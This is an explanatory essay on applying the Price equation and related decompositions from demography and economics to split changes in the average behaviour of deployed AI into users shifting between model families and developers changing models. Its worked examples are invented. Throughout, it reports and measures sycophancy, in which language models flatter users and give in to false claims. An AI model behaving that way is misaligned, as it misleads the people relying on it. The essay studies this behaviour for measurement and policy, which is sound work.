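# Splitting change in AI behaviour into shifts between model families and changes within them, using the Price equation

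## Two ways the average behaviour of AI in use can change

The average behaviour of the AI systems people use can change because people move from one model family to another, or because developers change the families. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, splits such a change exactly into these two parts. Economists use closely related formulas to study why a country's factories become more productive.

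Researchers call a language model's tendency to flatter its users and adopt their beliefs, sometimes against the facts, sycophancy. If the assistants in use flatter people less this year than last, users may have moved to less flattering models, or developers may have changed the models that people already used. We can't tell which happened from the average alone, because either can produce the same fall.

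A change in the average price of AI use is ambiguous in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the effective price American businesses pay per million tokens, the pieces of text providers use to measure usage, fell about 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Sellers may have cut their prices, but some of the fall may also come from buyers who switched to cheaper models whose prices had not changed. The share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable and usually the most expensive, fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

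### Variational and transformational change

The biologist Richard Lewontin drew the distinction in general form. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call a theory of change transformational if the whole changes because each member goes through the change. Their biological example is Lamarck's account of the giraffe, in which necks became longer over time because each giraffe stretched to reach the treetops and passed the result on. Another example is the population of stars, which evolves because every star passes through the same life history, from main sequence to red giant to white dwarf.

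Darwin's theory is variational. Members of a population differ from the start, and the average shifts because some types persist while others disappear, "without any successive changes in the individual members". On this account, the average giraffe neck lengthens because long-necked giraffes leave more offspring than short-necked ones, even though no giraffe has stretched its neck.

Suppose the average restaurant lunch in a town becomes less salty. The cooks may have put less salt in their dishes, which is transformational change. Or the recipes may have stayed the same while customers moved to restaurants that use less salt, which is variational change.

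Variational change, in which users move between model families, can alter the average behaviour of AI only if the families differ in that behaviour. If every restaurant salted its food alike, customers could switch restaurants without changing the saltiness of the average lunch. Levins and Lewontin describe this kind of change as variation in space turning into variation in time. There is evidence that model families do differ. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran identical tests on models from many vendors, covering four years of releases. Whether a model held its position under pressure varied with its generation, while how it held the position varied with the laboratory that built it. Users who switch between laboratories' models can therefore change the average way that models hold their positions, whereas the difference between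 generations suggests that developers changed their own models.

Differences between model families may be shrinking. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared the responses of 32 models from six families to 10,000 shared prompts. Families formed distinct clusters, but the distances between them decreased over time. If families are also converging on a particular trait, shifts of users between families will have less effect on that trait's average. But the distances summarise whole responses, so families could become more alike overall while differing more in how much they flatter users.

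Variational change seems to occur outside the evolution of living things, although Levins and Lewontin also wrote that, as far as anyone knew, no other historical process has this form. Customers who shift between restaurants with fixed recipes fit the definition, and so do buyers who shift between unchanged models. Whether AI is evolving in any richer Darwinian sense is a separate dispute. In AI, both kinds of change happen at once, so it is useful to ask how much of each there was.

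### The terms of the calculation

A **trait score** is a number for one behaviour of one model version, such as the percentage of test conversations in which the model gives in to a user's false claim. Scores can be averaged together only if they measure the same behaviour, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that studies of sycophancy often capture different behaviours under the same label.

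A **version** is one fixed release of a model, with its own weights (the numbers set during training) and default settings. A product name is too loose a unit because behaviour can change while the name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 on telling prime numbers from composite ones, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The definition includes default settings because behaviour can also depend on how people reach the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found such differences, while most evaluations go through the programming interface.

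A **lineage** is a series of versions treated as one continuing unit, usually a model family from one developer. Behaviour within a lineage need not change steadily in one direction. For Google's Gemini, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise and the fall are both statistically clear, though the study rates the rise as a small effect. Someone who used Gemini throughout would have met more sycophancy and then less without changing assistant.

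A lineage's **usage share** is the fraction of all use that goes to it at one date. Use can be counted in tokens, requests, users or spending, and the choice can change the shares considerably. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) uses consumer survey data and puts ChatGPT at 58% of primary assistants and Gemini at 25%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many companies' models. Google and Anthropic together held more than half of all use there until September 2025. The two sources cover different dates and different people, but the markets they describe are clearly different.

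A model's share of use can also change without anybody switching models. Demirer and colleagues found that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took a substantial share from Google and Anthropic, but they did not see it cause immediate substitution away from other models. In a growing market, a new model can reduce the shares of existing models by bringing in new use. "Users moved" is therefore shorthand that also covers new users and new uses arriving unevenly across models.

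The **population mean** is the average trait score of all lineages, weighted by usage share. Unlike an unweighted average of models, it approximates the behaviour encountered in typical use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates and finds only a small and statistically insignificant upward trend since 2024. Each model counts once in that trend, however many people use it, so the sycophancy users encounter could have risen or fallen over the same period, depending on which models they used.

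The numbers in the following example are invented. Two lineages, A and B, make up the whole market, and the trait score is the percentage of test conversations in which the model gives in to a false claim.

| | Lineage A | Lineage B | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 75% of use, score 60 | 25% of use, score 20 | 50 |
| This year, if only users move | 50% of use, score 60 | 50% of use, score 20 | 40 |
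| This year, if only developers change the models | 75% of use, score 50 | 25% of use, score 10 | 40 |

The mean falls by ten points in both cases. It can also stay the same while market shares and scores both change. Suppose A scores 60, its competitor scores 20, and each has half the use, so the mean is 40. If A grows to three quarters of the market while both developers lower their scores by ten points, the mean is still 40. Someone who watched only the mean would conclude that nothing had changed.

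### Telling the two apart in practice

When a new version replaces an old one in the same model family, that counts as change within the family, even though each customer had to choose the newer model. Rapid turnover among popular models therefore doesn't prove that most change in average behaviour comes from users moving between families. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 held around 60% of use, and that none of them had existed in February. But they also found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took their use mainly from earlier Sonnet models.

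*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) shows both kinds of replacement on one serving platform. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months and then lost share, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became prominent. The shift to Qwen3-32B was between families, while the shift to DeepSeek-V3.2 was within one, if all of DeepSeek's models count as a single family.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a trend across successive releases that developers are changing their models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how unusual a model's answer is when it has to pick a single word, and tested whether newer models give more conventional answers. A pooled trend could appear merely because the laboratories with conventional models had recently released more of them, so the study looked within the lineages of six major developers, 58 models in all, and still found a decline in unusual answers.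 The decline was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.27 with release order, and randomly reshuffling the releases would produce one that strong about 4% of the time. This is good evidence of change within lineages, but it doesn't show how the average answer people received changed, because the test gives little-used and popular models equal weight.

### Why the division matters

Some measures affect which AI people use, so they work by the first route, moving use between lineages. An employer or a phone maker can select a different default assistant, a government department can write a limit on sycophancy into its purchasing rules, and a regulator can require companies to publish trait scores so that customers can compare them. Other measures work by the second route, changing behaviour within a lineage through training and release decisions. These decisions include what data a developer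 trains on, what behaviour it rewards, and what tests a version must pass before release.

In the constructed example, a regulator who saw the mean fall from 50 to 40 might credit the developers' training methods. If only users had moved, that credit would be misplaced, and the mean would return to 50 if they moved back. If the developers had instead lowered both scores by ten points, the mean would be ten points lower than before for any given division of users between the two model families.

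Measures aimed at the choice of model are also limited, because they can lower the population mean only to the level of the least sycophantic lineage available. Going lower requires someone to build a different model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it.

Recent work on open models, whose developers publish intermediate stages of training, gives some idea of where in training a developer would have to intervene. A model first learns to predict text in bulk (pre-training), then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually to produce the answers that raters prefer (preference alignment). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, through every stage and traced most of the sycophancy to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.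 Many people instead blame preference alignment, reasonably assuming that raters like to hear that they are right.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five lineages and distinguished two behaviours. Every base model, meaning one that has only been pre-trained, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint after further training. A developer who adjusted only the preference stage would therefore probably leave much of the deference to claims in the prompt in place. Both studies concern open models, and the large commercial lineages may differ.

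A measure aimed at one route can also produce change through the other. A rule that makes companies publish trait scores is aimed at customers' choices and may lead them to switch models, but it may also embarrass a developer into retraining its model, which counts as change within a lineage. The division shows how much change occurred between and within lineages, but finding the cause takes further evidence.

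### Origins, and the missing calculation

George Price published the equation while working on the mathematics of natural selection, in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) and *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics* (1972). It needs a population whose members have a measurable characteristic, and a way of matching members at the earlier date with their descendants at the later one. Because it doesn't require genes, it can also be used outside biology. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to how learning algorithms adjust themselves.

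Economists have made the same kind of division when studying factories. A country's manufacturing can become more productive because each plant improves or because production moves to the better plants. Martin Baily, Charles Hulten and David Campbell published *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants* in 1992, and later studies cite it, including *The Impact of Plant-level Resource Reallocations and Technical Progress* (Petrin, White and Reiter, 2009). *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) reviewed this research and found that production shifted between individual producers continually and on a large scale, with much of the shifting inside sectors. It also found that the contribution credited to reallocation depends somewhat on the formula and the way things are measured, which matters for anyone who borrows the method.

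As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the calculation for deployed AI. Demirer and colleagues came closest. They weighted models' scores on a capability index by the tokens each model processed, and found that the score of the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. They did not work out how much of the rise came from use moving to more capable lineages and how much from lineages becoming more capable. Their index also measures capability rather than behaviour such as flattery.

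*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies this type of two-part formula to the adoption of models rather than to their behaviour. It splits the growth in researchers' use of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, into rising adoption within groups of authors and a changing mix of groups. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the Price equation in developing a model of AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each receives. The model is theoretical and contains no measurements of systems in use.

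Existing work has separately scored traits without weighting them by usage, weighted capability by usage, and applied the two-part formula to adoption. Combining these methods to study the behaviour of AI in use is a proposal. There are worked examples of such an analysis in biology and economics, but none yet for the AI market.

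## Deriving the Price equation for AI usage

The calculation starts from each model family's use and trait score at two dates. The table gives these numbers, and everything calculated from them, for an invented market of two families. The trait score is again the percentage of test conversations in which the model gives in to a false claim.

| Quantity | Family A | Family B | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
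| Earlier use, x | 600 | 400 | X = 1,000 |
| Later use, x' | 1,000 | 1,000 | X' = 2,000 |
| Earlier usage share, s = x/X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Later usage share, s' = x'/X' | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Growth factor, w = x'/x | 1.67 | 2.5 | W = X'/X = 2 |
| Relative growth, w/W | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Earlier trait score, z | 20 | 10 | Z = 16 |
| Later trait score, z' | 14 | 12 | Z' = 13 |
| Change in trait score, Δz = z' − z | −6 | +2 | ΔZ = −3 |

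Lowercase letters refer to a single lineage and capitals to the whole market. A prime marks the later date, and Δ means the later value minus the earlier one. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) uses almost the same notation for Danish firms, with employment in place of AI use and labour productivity in place of the trait score.

**Relative growth** is a lineage's growth factor divided by the whole market's, and it corresponds to fitness in biology. Use of family A rose by two thirds while total use doubled, so A's relative growth was below 1 and it lost share.

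A lineage's later figures cover all its use at the later date, however much its behaviour has changed. Frank (2012) stresses this point in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* because s' is easily misread as the share of later use that still has the old score. Family A's later share is half the market, although no version of A in use by then still scores 20. The derivation also assumes that every lineage is present at both dates, since entry and exit need separate terms.

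### From two averages to two terms

With Σ standing for a sum over all lineages, the change in the population mean is:

ΔZ = Σs'z' − Σsz

A lineage's use grows by the factor w while total use grows by W, so its later share is its earlier share times its relative growth:

s' = x'/X' = wx/(WX) = s(w/W)

The later score is the earlier score plus its change, z' = z + Δz. Putting both into the formula for ΔZ gives:

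ΔZ = Σs(w/W)(z + Δz) − Σsz

Now gather everything that contains z in one sum and everything that contains Δz in another, and take out the common factor 1/W:

ΔZ = (1/W)Σs(w − W)z + (1/W)ΣswΔz

The sum containing Δz is the usage-weighted average of w times Δz, which statisticians write as E(wΔz). The sum containing z is a covariance in disguise. A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the usage-weighted covariance of growth and trait score is:

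Cov(w, z) = Σs(w − W)(z − Z)

This has z − Z where the derivation has z, but the difference has no effect. Subtracting Z from every score takes away Z times Σs(w − W), and that sum is zero because W is the usage-weighted average of w. The result is the Price equation:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(wΔz)/W

Cov(w, z)/W is the **sorting term**, the part of the change that comes from use moving between lineages. It is negative if lineages with above-average scores grew more slowly than the market. E(wΔz)/W is the **within-lineage term**, the part that comes from changes in scores within each lineage.

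For the two families, the covariance is 0.6 × (1.67 − 2) × (20 − 16) + 0.4 × (2.5 − 2) × (10 − 16) = −0.8 − 1.2 = −2, and dividing by W gives a sorting term of −1. The average of wΔz is 0.6 × 1.67 × (−6) + 0.4 × 2.5 × 2 = −6 + 2 = −4, and dividing by W gives a within-lineage term of −2. The two terms add up to −3, the full change from 16 to 13.

Price (1970) derived the equation for genes, with the frequency of a gene in each parent as the trait and the number of offspring in place of growth in use. The same paper also applies the equation to students on a course. If a student's chance of passing depends on IQ, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the covariance term alone gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start and those who finish. If the course does change IQs, the difference also depends on the other term.

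Price was surprised that nobody seemed to have recognised so simple a relation before. His explanation was that geneticists mostly studied species with two copies of each gene, where the covariance takes a form so simple that it is hard to see. But Alan Robertson in 1966 and C. C. Li in 1967 had already published similar equations, as Frank points out in the 2012 review. In his 1972 paper, Price extended the equation to groups within groups, using it again to split each group's own change. This is useful for a model family with several versions in use at once.

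### The same split in shares

The covariance form is helpful for reasoning, but there is a simpler way to do the sums. Since s(w/W) is just the later share s', the quantity s(w/W − 1) is the change in share, Δs. The Price equation then becomes:

ΔZ = ΣΔs(z − Z) + Σs'Δz

The sorting term is now the sum, over all lineages, of each lineage's change in share times its earlier score minus the earlier mean. The within-lineage term is the sum of each lineage's change in score times its later share.

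Family A lost a tenth of the market and had scored 4 points above the mean, so it contributes −0.1 × 4 = −0.4 to sorting. Family B gained that tenth and had scored 6 points below the mean, so it contributes 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Together they again give a sorting term of −1. The change within lineages is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 2 = −2.

The within-lineage term is negative even though family B became more sycophantic, because B's developer added 1 point to the population mean while A's developer removed 3. A table of contributions by lineage is therefore worth publishing beside the two totals, but the contributions to sorting need some care. B's sorting contribution of −0.6 depends on comparing its score with the population mean of 16. Multiplying each change in share by the raw score instead gives −2 for A and +1 for B. The total is still −1 because the changes in share add up to zero.

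The share form also avoids a common mistake when using software. An ordinary covariance function counts every lineage equally, regardless of how much each is used. For the two families it would give a sorting term of −1.04 instead of −1, or −2.08 if the function divides by one less than the number of lineages, as many do by default. Adding either figure to the within-lineage term would give the wrong total change. Price wrote that recognising the covariance did not help with numerical calculation, but did help with reasoning about evolution and building models.

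### Slope times variance

One piece of that reasoning comes from rewriting the covariance as a product:

Cov(w, z) = slope × Var(z)

We can plot each lineage's growth factor against its trait score and fit the best straight line, weighting each lineage by its earlier use. The slope is the change in growth factor for each extra point of trait score. Var(z) is the variance of the scores, the usage-weighted average of their squared distances from the mean.

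In the two-family market, the variance is 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24. Family A scored ten points higher than B and its growth factor was 0.83 lower, so the slope is −0.083. Multiplying the variance by the slope gives −2, the same covariance as before.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, interprets this product as a mathematical form of Darwin's basic argument that selection needs both variation in a trait and an association between the trait and fitness. If either is missing, the product is zero, so sorting cannot change the mean when all lineages have the same score.

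Gardner argues that the formula does not require growth to follow a straight line, and Price had already noted that the line gives the exact effect on the population even when it fits the individual points badly. Another constructed example shows how badly it can fit. Four lineages each have a quarter of all use. Two score 10 and two score 50, so the mean is 30.

| | Trait score | Relative growth | Later share |
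|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage C | 10 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Lineage D | 10 | 1.4 | 35% |
| Lineage E | 50 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Lineage F | 50 | 2.0 | 50% |

Sorting raised the mean trait score from 30 to 34, as the high scorers' combined share rose from 50% to 60%. This happened even though one low scorer gained share, one high scorer lost share, and the correlation between score and growth is only 0.27, so score accounts for about 7% of the variation in growth.

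A weak correlation can do this because the sorting term is the product of the correlation, the standard deviation of relative growth and the standard deviation of the trait scores. Both standard deviations are large here. If the lineages had scored 28 and 32 instead of 10 and 50, with the same growth, the correlation would still be 0.27, but sorting would have raised the mean by only 0.4 points. So we can't tell from a weak correlation alone whether sorting matters for a trait.

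### True of any data

The derivation uses only the definitions of shares, growth and averages, and assumes nothing about how users or developers behave. The Price equation is therefore an identity, so it holds for any figures, including wrong ones. If a test exaggerates one family's sycophancy and this makes the measured change in the mean wrong, the equation will still split that change exactly.

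Critics have dismissed the Price equation because it is a mathematical identity. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game does need to be told this. On that view, the equation defines selection and transmission, but predicting how much of either will occur requires a model with further assumptions. Frank, who had called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, defends it in the 2012 review as a way to rewrite the same total so that its parts are visible.

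The critics are right that the equation explains nothing by itself. But an identity is what we want for accounting, because its parts must add up exactly to the observed change. If they don't, there is a mistake in the data or the arithmetic.

The equation also can't predict the next change, because growth and changes in score are inputs known only after the interval ends. Even if these inputs repeat, the change in the mean can differ. For example, if families A and B again have growth factors of 1.67 and 2.5 and change their scores by −6 and +2, A's share falls from 50% to 40%. But A now starts the interval with a score of 14 against B's 12, so the shift to B lowers the mean by only 0.2 points. Change within lineages lowers it by another 1.2, for a total fall of 1.4 points, compared with 3 in the previous interval.

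By then A scores 8 and B scores 14. If the growth factors stay the same, B will keep gaining share, and sorting will raise the mean by about 0.55 points in the next interval. A forecaster who carried the original −1 forward would wrongly predict a fall.

A forecast therefore needs a model of why lineages grow and why developers change them. Population geneticists have such models for genes, and the additional assumptions let them follow a population through many generations. Frank notes that the equation can be used to deduce the later population from assumed growth and changes in score, or to work out the growth and changes from the earlier and later populations. Usage records and test scores support the second use.

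### The same rule in demography and economics

A shorter derivation shows why several fields arrived at similar formulas. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, starts from the product rule for finite differences, which describes how the product of two numbers, b and x, changes when both of them change:

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x'Δb

A lineage contributes its trait score z times its usage share s to the population mean. This product is the area of a rectangle with width s and height z. When both change, the area changes by zΔs for the change in width at the old height, plus s'Δz for the change in height at the new width s'. Adding up all the rectangles gives the change in the population mean, ΔZ = ΣzΔs + Σs'Δz, which is the share form without the comparison with the mean. Using the new width in the second term is a choice, and other formulas treat the overlap between the two changes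 differently.

Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition of this kind in 1955 to compare rates between populations. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die at higher rates. In Frank's account, one part of the difference comes from age composition, with the death rate at each age held constant. The other part comes from differences in the death rate at each age, weighted by the second population's age composition. Age groups correspond to lineages in the AI calculation.

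The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder developed separately in 1973, splits the gap in average pay between two groups of workers into two parts. A regression estimates how much pay rises with education and other characteristics. The first part of the gap comes from one group having more education, for example, and the second from the groups receiving different pay for the same education. Economists often care most about the second part because it may reflect discrimination. According to Frank, the mathematics is identical in all these fields and only the causal question differs.

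Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, find that the Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder methods have the same aim but are framed quite differently, and coincide only in special circumstances. Both use the product rule, but Kitagawa applies it to group shares and group rates, while Oaxaca and Blinder apply it to average characteristics and regression coefficients.

The AI calculation is closer to Kitagawa's. The Price equation also matches earlier members with their descendants, which a comparison of two countries doesn't need.

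### Behaviours that are not numbers

Some behaviours have no natural score. A model asked for something risky may refuse, comply, or hedge by giving a partial or heavily qualified answer. Numbering these responses 0, 1 and 2 would make it possible to average them, but a different numbering could turn a rise in the average into a fall.

Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives the example of a child who picks only the red balls from a bin of red, green and blue ones. The child has clearly selected for colour, yet the average "colour number" may go up, go down or stay the same, depending on which number each colour is given. Mann instead writes each colour as a list with a single 1 in it, so that red is (1, 0, 0) and green is (0, 1, 0). Averaging these lists gives the share of each colour, and the Price equation then splits the change in the whole distribution.

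A model family gives a mixture of responses, so its entry is a list of percentages. In this constructed example, the two families have the same usage shares as before. A falls from 60% to 50% of use, and B rises from 40% to 50%.

| | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50% → 30% | 10% → 30% | 40% → 40% |
| Family B | 10% → 10% | 30% → 40% | 60% → 50% |
| Population | 34% → 20% | 18% → 35% | 48% → 45% |
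| Sorting term, in points | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Within-lineage term, in points | −10 | +15 | −5 |

Compliance fell by 3 points overall because B's developer made it comply less often, even though use moved towards the more compliant family. Each row of changes adds up to zero, since when one response becomes less common, another must become more common.

Running the ordinary equation three times, once for each response, would give the same figures. Mann concedes that the list version is a relatively slight change from this, but it keeps the three results together and shows that they are parts of one distribution.

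Mann is doubtful about scales that only rank behaviour, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe" flattery. Averaging the ranks assumes that the steps between them are equal. The usual substitute is the median, but the Price equation cannot split a change in the median because it isn't a weighted sum. The equation can still include the grades as separate categories. Demirer and colleagues found a rise in the capability of the median token, which one would have to recalculate as a mean to divide it between sorting and change within lineages.

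## Choosing a formula for entry, exit and simultaneous change

In the form derived so far, the Price equation requires every lineage to be present at both dates. AI developers launch new model families and retire old ones, so real data will often not meet this condition. When a lineage's share and score both change, we also have to decide which term should include the overlap between the two changes. Economists studying factories have faced both problems and have several formulas for handling them. The parts add up to the same total in every formula, but new arrivals can appear to raise the average under one formula and lower it under another.

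In the following invented market, lineages A and B continue, C leaves and D enters. The trait score is the same measure of sycophancy as before, and we assume D is a new lineage, not C under another name.

| | Earlier share | Later share | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 | 14 |
| Lineage B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 10 | 12 |
| Lineage C | 0.20 | – | 30 | – |
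| Lineage D | – | 0.25 | – | 16 |
| Population mean | | | 19 | 13.8 |

The mean falls by 5.2 points.

### Adding entry and exit to the Price equation

The shares at each date add up to 1. Subtracting the same number R from every score therefore lowers both means by R and leaves the change between them as it was:

ΔZ = Σs'(z' − R) − Σs(z − R)

A new lineage appears only in the first sum, where it contributes s'(z' − R). A lineage that leaves appears only in the second and contributes −s(z − R). R is thus the reference level for arrivals and departures, and its value does not affect the total.

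The formula that Baily, Hulten and Campbell used in 1992 is a plainly bad choice because it has no reference level, which is the same as setting R to zero. D would then contribute 0.25 × 16 = +4 and C would contribute −6. Melitz and Polanec (2015) point out in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* that entry always counts as positive under this formula, however unproductive the new firms are. Likewise, a new AI model that hardly ever gave in to false claims would still count as raising sycophancy.

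Foster and colleagues set R to the earlier population mean, Z. Holm shows that the result is the Price equation with two terms added:

ΔZ = ΣΔs(z − Z) + Σs'Δz + entry + exit

The two sums cover only the continuing lineages, and they are the sorting and within-lineage terms from the share form of the Price equation. Entry is s'(z' − Z) for each new lineage, and exit is −s(z − Z) for each one that leaves. Foster and colleagues then make one further split. Since the later share s' is the earlier share plus its change, s + Δs, the within-lineage term divides in two:

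Σs'Δz = ΣsΔz + ΣΔsΔz

They keep ΣsΔz as the within-lineage term, which is how much the average score would have changed if shares had stayed constant. The other part, ΣΔsΔz, is the **cross term**. In the rectangle picture, each lineage's part of the cross term is the corner whose area is the change in width times the change in height.

For the four lineages, the terms are:

- Sorting: −0.1 × (20 − 19) + 0.05 × (10 − 19) = −0.55
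- Within: 0.5 × (−6) + 0.3 × 2 = −2.4
- Cross: −0.1 × (−6) + 0.05 × 2 = +0.7
- Entry: 0.25 × (16 − 19) = −0.75
- Exit: −0.2 × (30 − 19) = −2.2

Most of the cross term comes from A. The within term weights A's six-point improvement by its original half share of use, but that share fell to 40%, so the cross term adds back 0.6 points. The other 0.1 comes from B, which gained users while becoming more sycophantic. The Price equation includes the cross term in its within-lineage term, which is therefore −2.4 + 0.7 = −1.7.

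### Averaging the two dates

Griliches and Regev (1992) found in *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry* that most productivity growth among Israeli industrial firms between 1979 and 1988 came from changes within firms. The formula economists associate with their work has no cross term because it uses averages of the two dates throughout. In Melitz and Polanec's version, R is halfway between the two population means, which is 16.4 here. The within term multiplies each continuing lineage's change in score by its average share. The sorting term multiplies each continuing lineage's change in share by its average score minus R.

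This gives −2.05 for within, −0.33 for sorting, −0.10 for entry and −2.72 for exit. The within term is the previous formula's −2.4 plus half of its cross term. Foster and colleagues object that this makes the within term less clear, because it is meant to capture change inside plants but now partly reflects movement between them. But they recommend a closely related formula when the data are noisy.

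D's contribution is now close to zero, although nothing about D has changed. Its score of 16 is 3 points below the earlier mean but only 0.4 points below the average of the two means.

### Comparing new lineages with the ones that stayed

Melitz and Polanec argue that both formulas attribute part of a general trend to turnover. Their example is an economy in which all firms are equally productive and improve at the same rate. In an AI version, every lineage scores 20 at the earlier date and 14 at the later one, and new lineages replace those that had a quarter of all use. The mean falls by 6 points, as it would have without turnover. Yet the formula of Foster and colleagues attributes −1.5 points of this change to entry, and the averaging formula attributes −0.75 points each to entry and exit.

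The remedy is to compare each group with the continuing lineages at the same date. Let K and K' be the usage-weighted mean scores of the continuing lineages at the two dates. The new lineages have a combined later share n and a mean score N, and the departing ones have a combined earlier share m and a mean score L. Then:

ΔZ = (K' − K) + n(N − K') + m(K − L)

Among A and B alone, the mean falls from 16.25 to 13.07, a change of −3.18. D scores 16, so the entry term is 0.25 × (16 − 13.07) = +0.73. This is the difference between the later market's mean of 13.8 and the 13.07 we would get if we removed D and scaled up A and B to fill the gap. C scored 30, so the exit term is 0.2 × (16.25 − 30) = −2.75.

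Melitz and Polanec then split the change among the survivors by a method that Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes published in 1996. At each date, the weighted mean equals the unweighted mean plus a covariance, which is positive if the lineages with more use have higher scores. The unweighted mean of A and B falls by 2.0, from 15 to 13, and the covariance falls by 1.18, from 1.25 to 0.07.

| | Foster and colleagues | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
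|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants compared with | 19 | 16.4 | 13.07 |
| Leavers compared with | 19 | 16.4 | 16.25 |
| Within | −2.4 | −2.05 | −2.0 (unweighted mean) |
| Sorting | −0.55 | −0.33 | −1.18 (covariance) |
| Cross | +0.7 | – | – |
| Entry | −0.75 | −0.10 | +0.73 |
| Exit | −2.2 | −2.72 | −2.75 |
| Total | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The entry term changes sign because D is less sycophantic than the market used to be but more sycophantic than its surviving competitors are now. The −0.75 is relevant to whether D is better than what people had last year, and the +0.73 to whether the market would be less sycophantic today without D.

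### What would users have chosen instead?

The second question has a hidden assumption that, without D, its users would have spread over A and B in proportion to those lineages' existing use. Zeng (2021), in *Frontier Firms, Inefficiency and Productivity Dynamics*, makes this assumption explicit by comparing the real market with an imagined one in which only continuing firms operate at the later date. Zeng presents the difference as the causal effect of entry, which seems too strong because the comparison also assumes that entrants had no influence on continuing firms. If A's developer retrained its model because D was attracting A's users, the improvement would count as change within A.

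Baldwin and Gu, whose method Zeng also reviews, instead assume that new firms replace the ones that close, so the old firms would have carried on if the entrants had not appeared. R is then the average score of the leavers. With R at 30, and averages of the two dates used elsewhere in the formula, D's entry contributes −3.5, exit contributes nothing, and sorting becomes +0.35. If D's users would otherwise have stayed with C, then D did a great deal to reduce sycophancy.

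We can't determine which assumption is right from usage shares alone. Some new models, such as the Sonnet models, gain their use mainly from older ones, while others, such as Grok Code Fast 1, do not appear to. To decide which assumption fits a new lineage, we would need records of what its users had used before.

A related disagreement is over whether entry and exit should cancel out when a newcomer scores exactly the same as the lineage it replaces. John Haltiwanger argued that they should. Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox reject this in their chapter of *Price and Productivity Measurement* (Diewert, Balk and colleagues, 2010), because a newcomer that only matches an old firm holds the average back if the continuing firms have improved in the meantime. The same reasoning seems right for AI. If most assistants have learned to resist false claims, launching one as compliant as last year's worst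 keeps average compliance higher than it would otherwise be.

### What the choice did in studies of factories

Foster and colleagues used census data on American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987 to test how much these decisions matter. They varied the measure of productivity as well as the weights. Multifactor productivity compares output with labour, capital and materials combined, while labour productivity compares it with labour alone. The table shows the percentage of productivity growth in the average industry that comes from each source under their formula with the cross term.

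| Productivity measure | Weights | Within | Sorting | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor | Output | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Labour, per hour | Output | 45 | −13 | 37 | 31 |
| Labour, per hour | Hours worked | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Labour, per worker | Employment | 74 | 8 | −11 | 29 |

The middle rows describe the same plants, years and measure of productivity. Changing the weights from output to hours raises the share of productivity growth within plants from 45% to 77% and turns the cross term from positive to negative.

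Errors in the data could produce this pattern. If a plant overstates its hours, its share of hours looks too large and its output per hour too low. Such errors push the cross term down and the within term up. When the weights are based on output, a plant that overstates its output has a share and a productivity that both look too large, which has the opposite effect. The averaging formula reduces the effect of these errors by averaging the two dates, and it puts the four within figures between 64% and 70%.

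But the cross term may also reflect real restructuring. In the steel industry, many plants became much more productive as they cut their workforces. Labour productivity per hour rose by about 30% over the decade, with 93% of the growth coming from within plants and −23% from the cross term. Foster and colleagues therefore don't attribute the whole difference to measurement error, and they warn that averaging can hide such restructuring.

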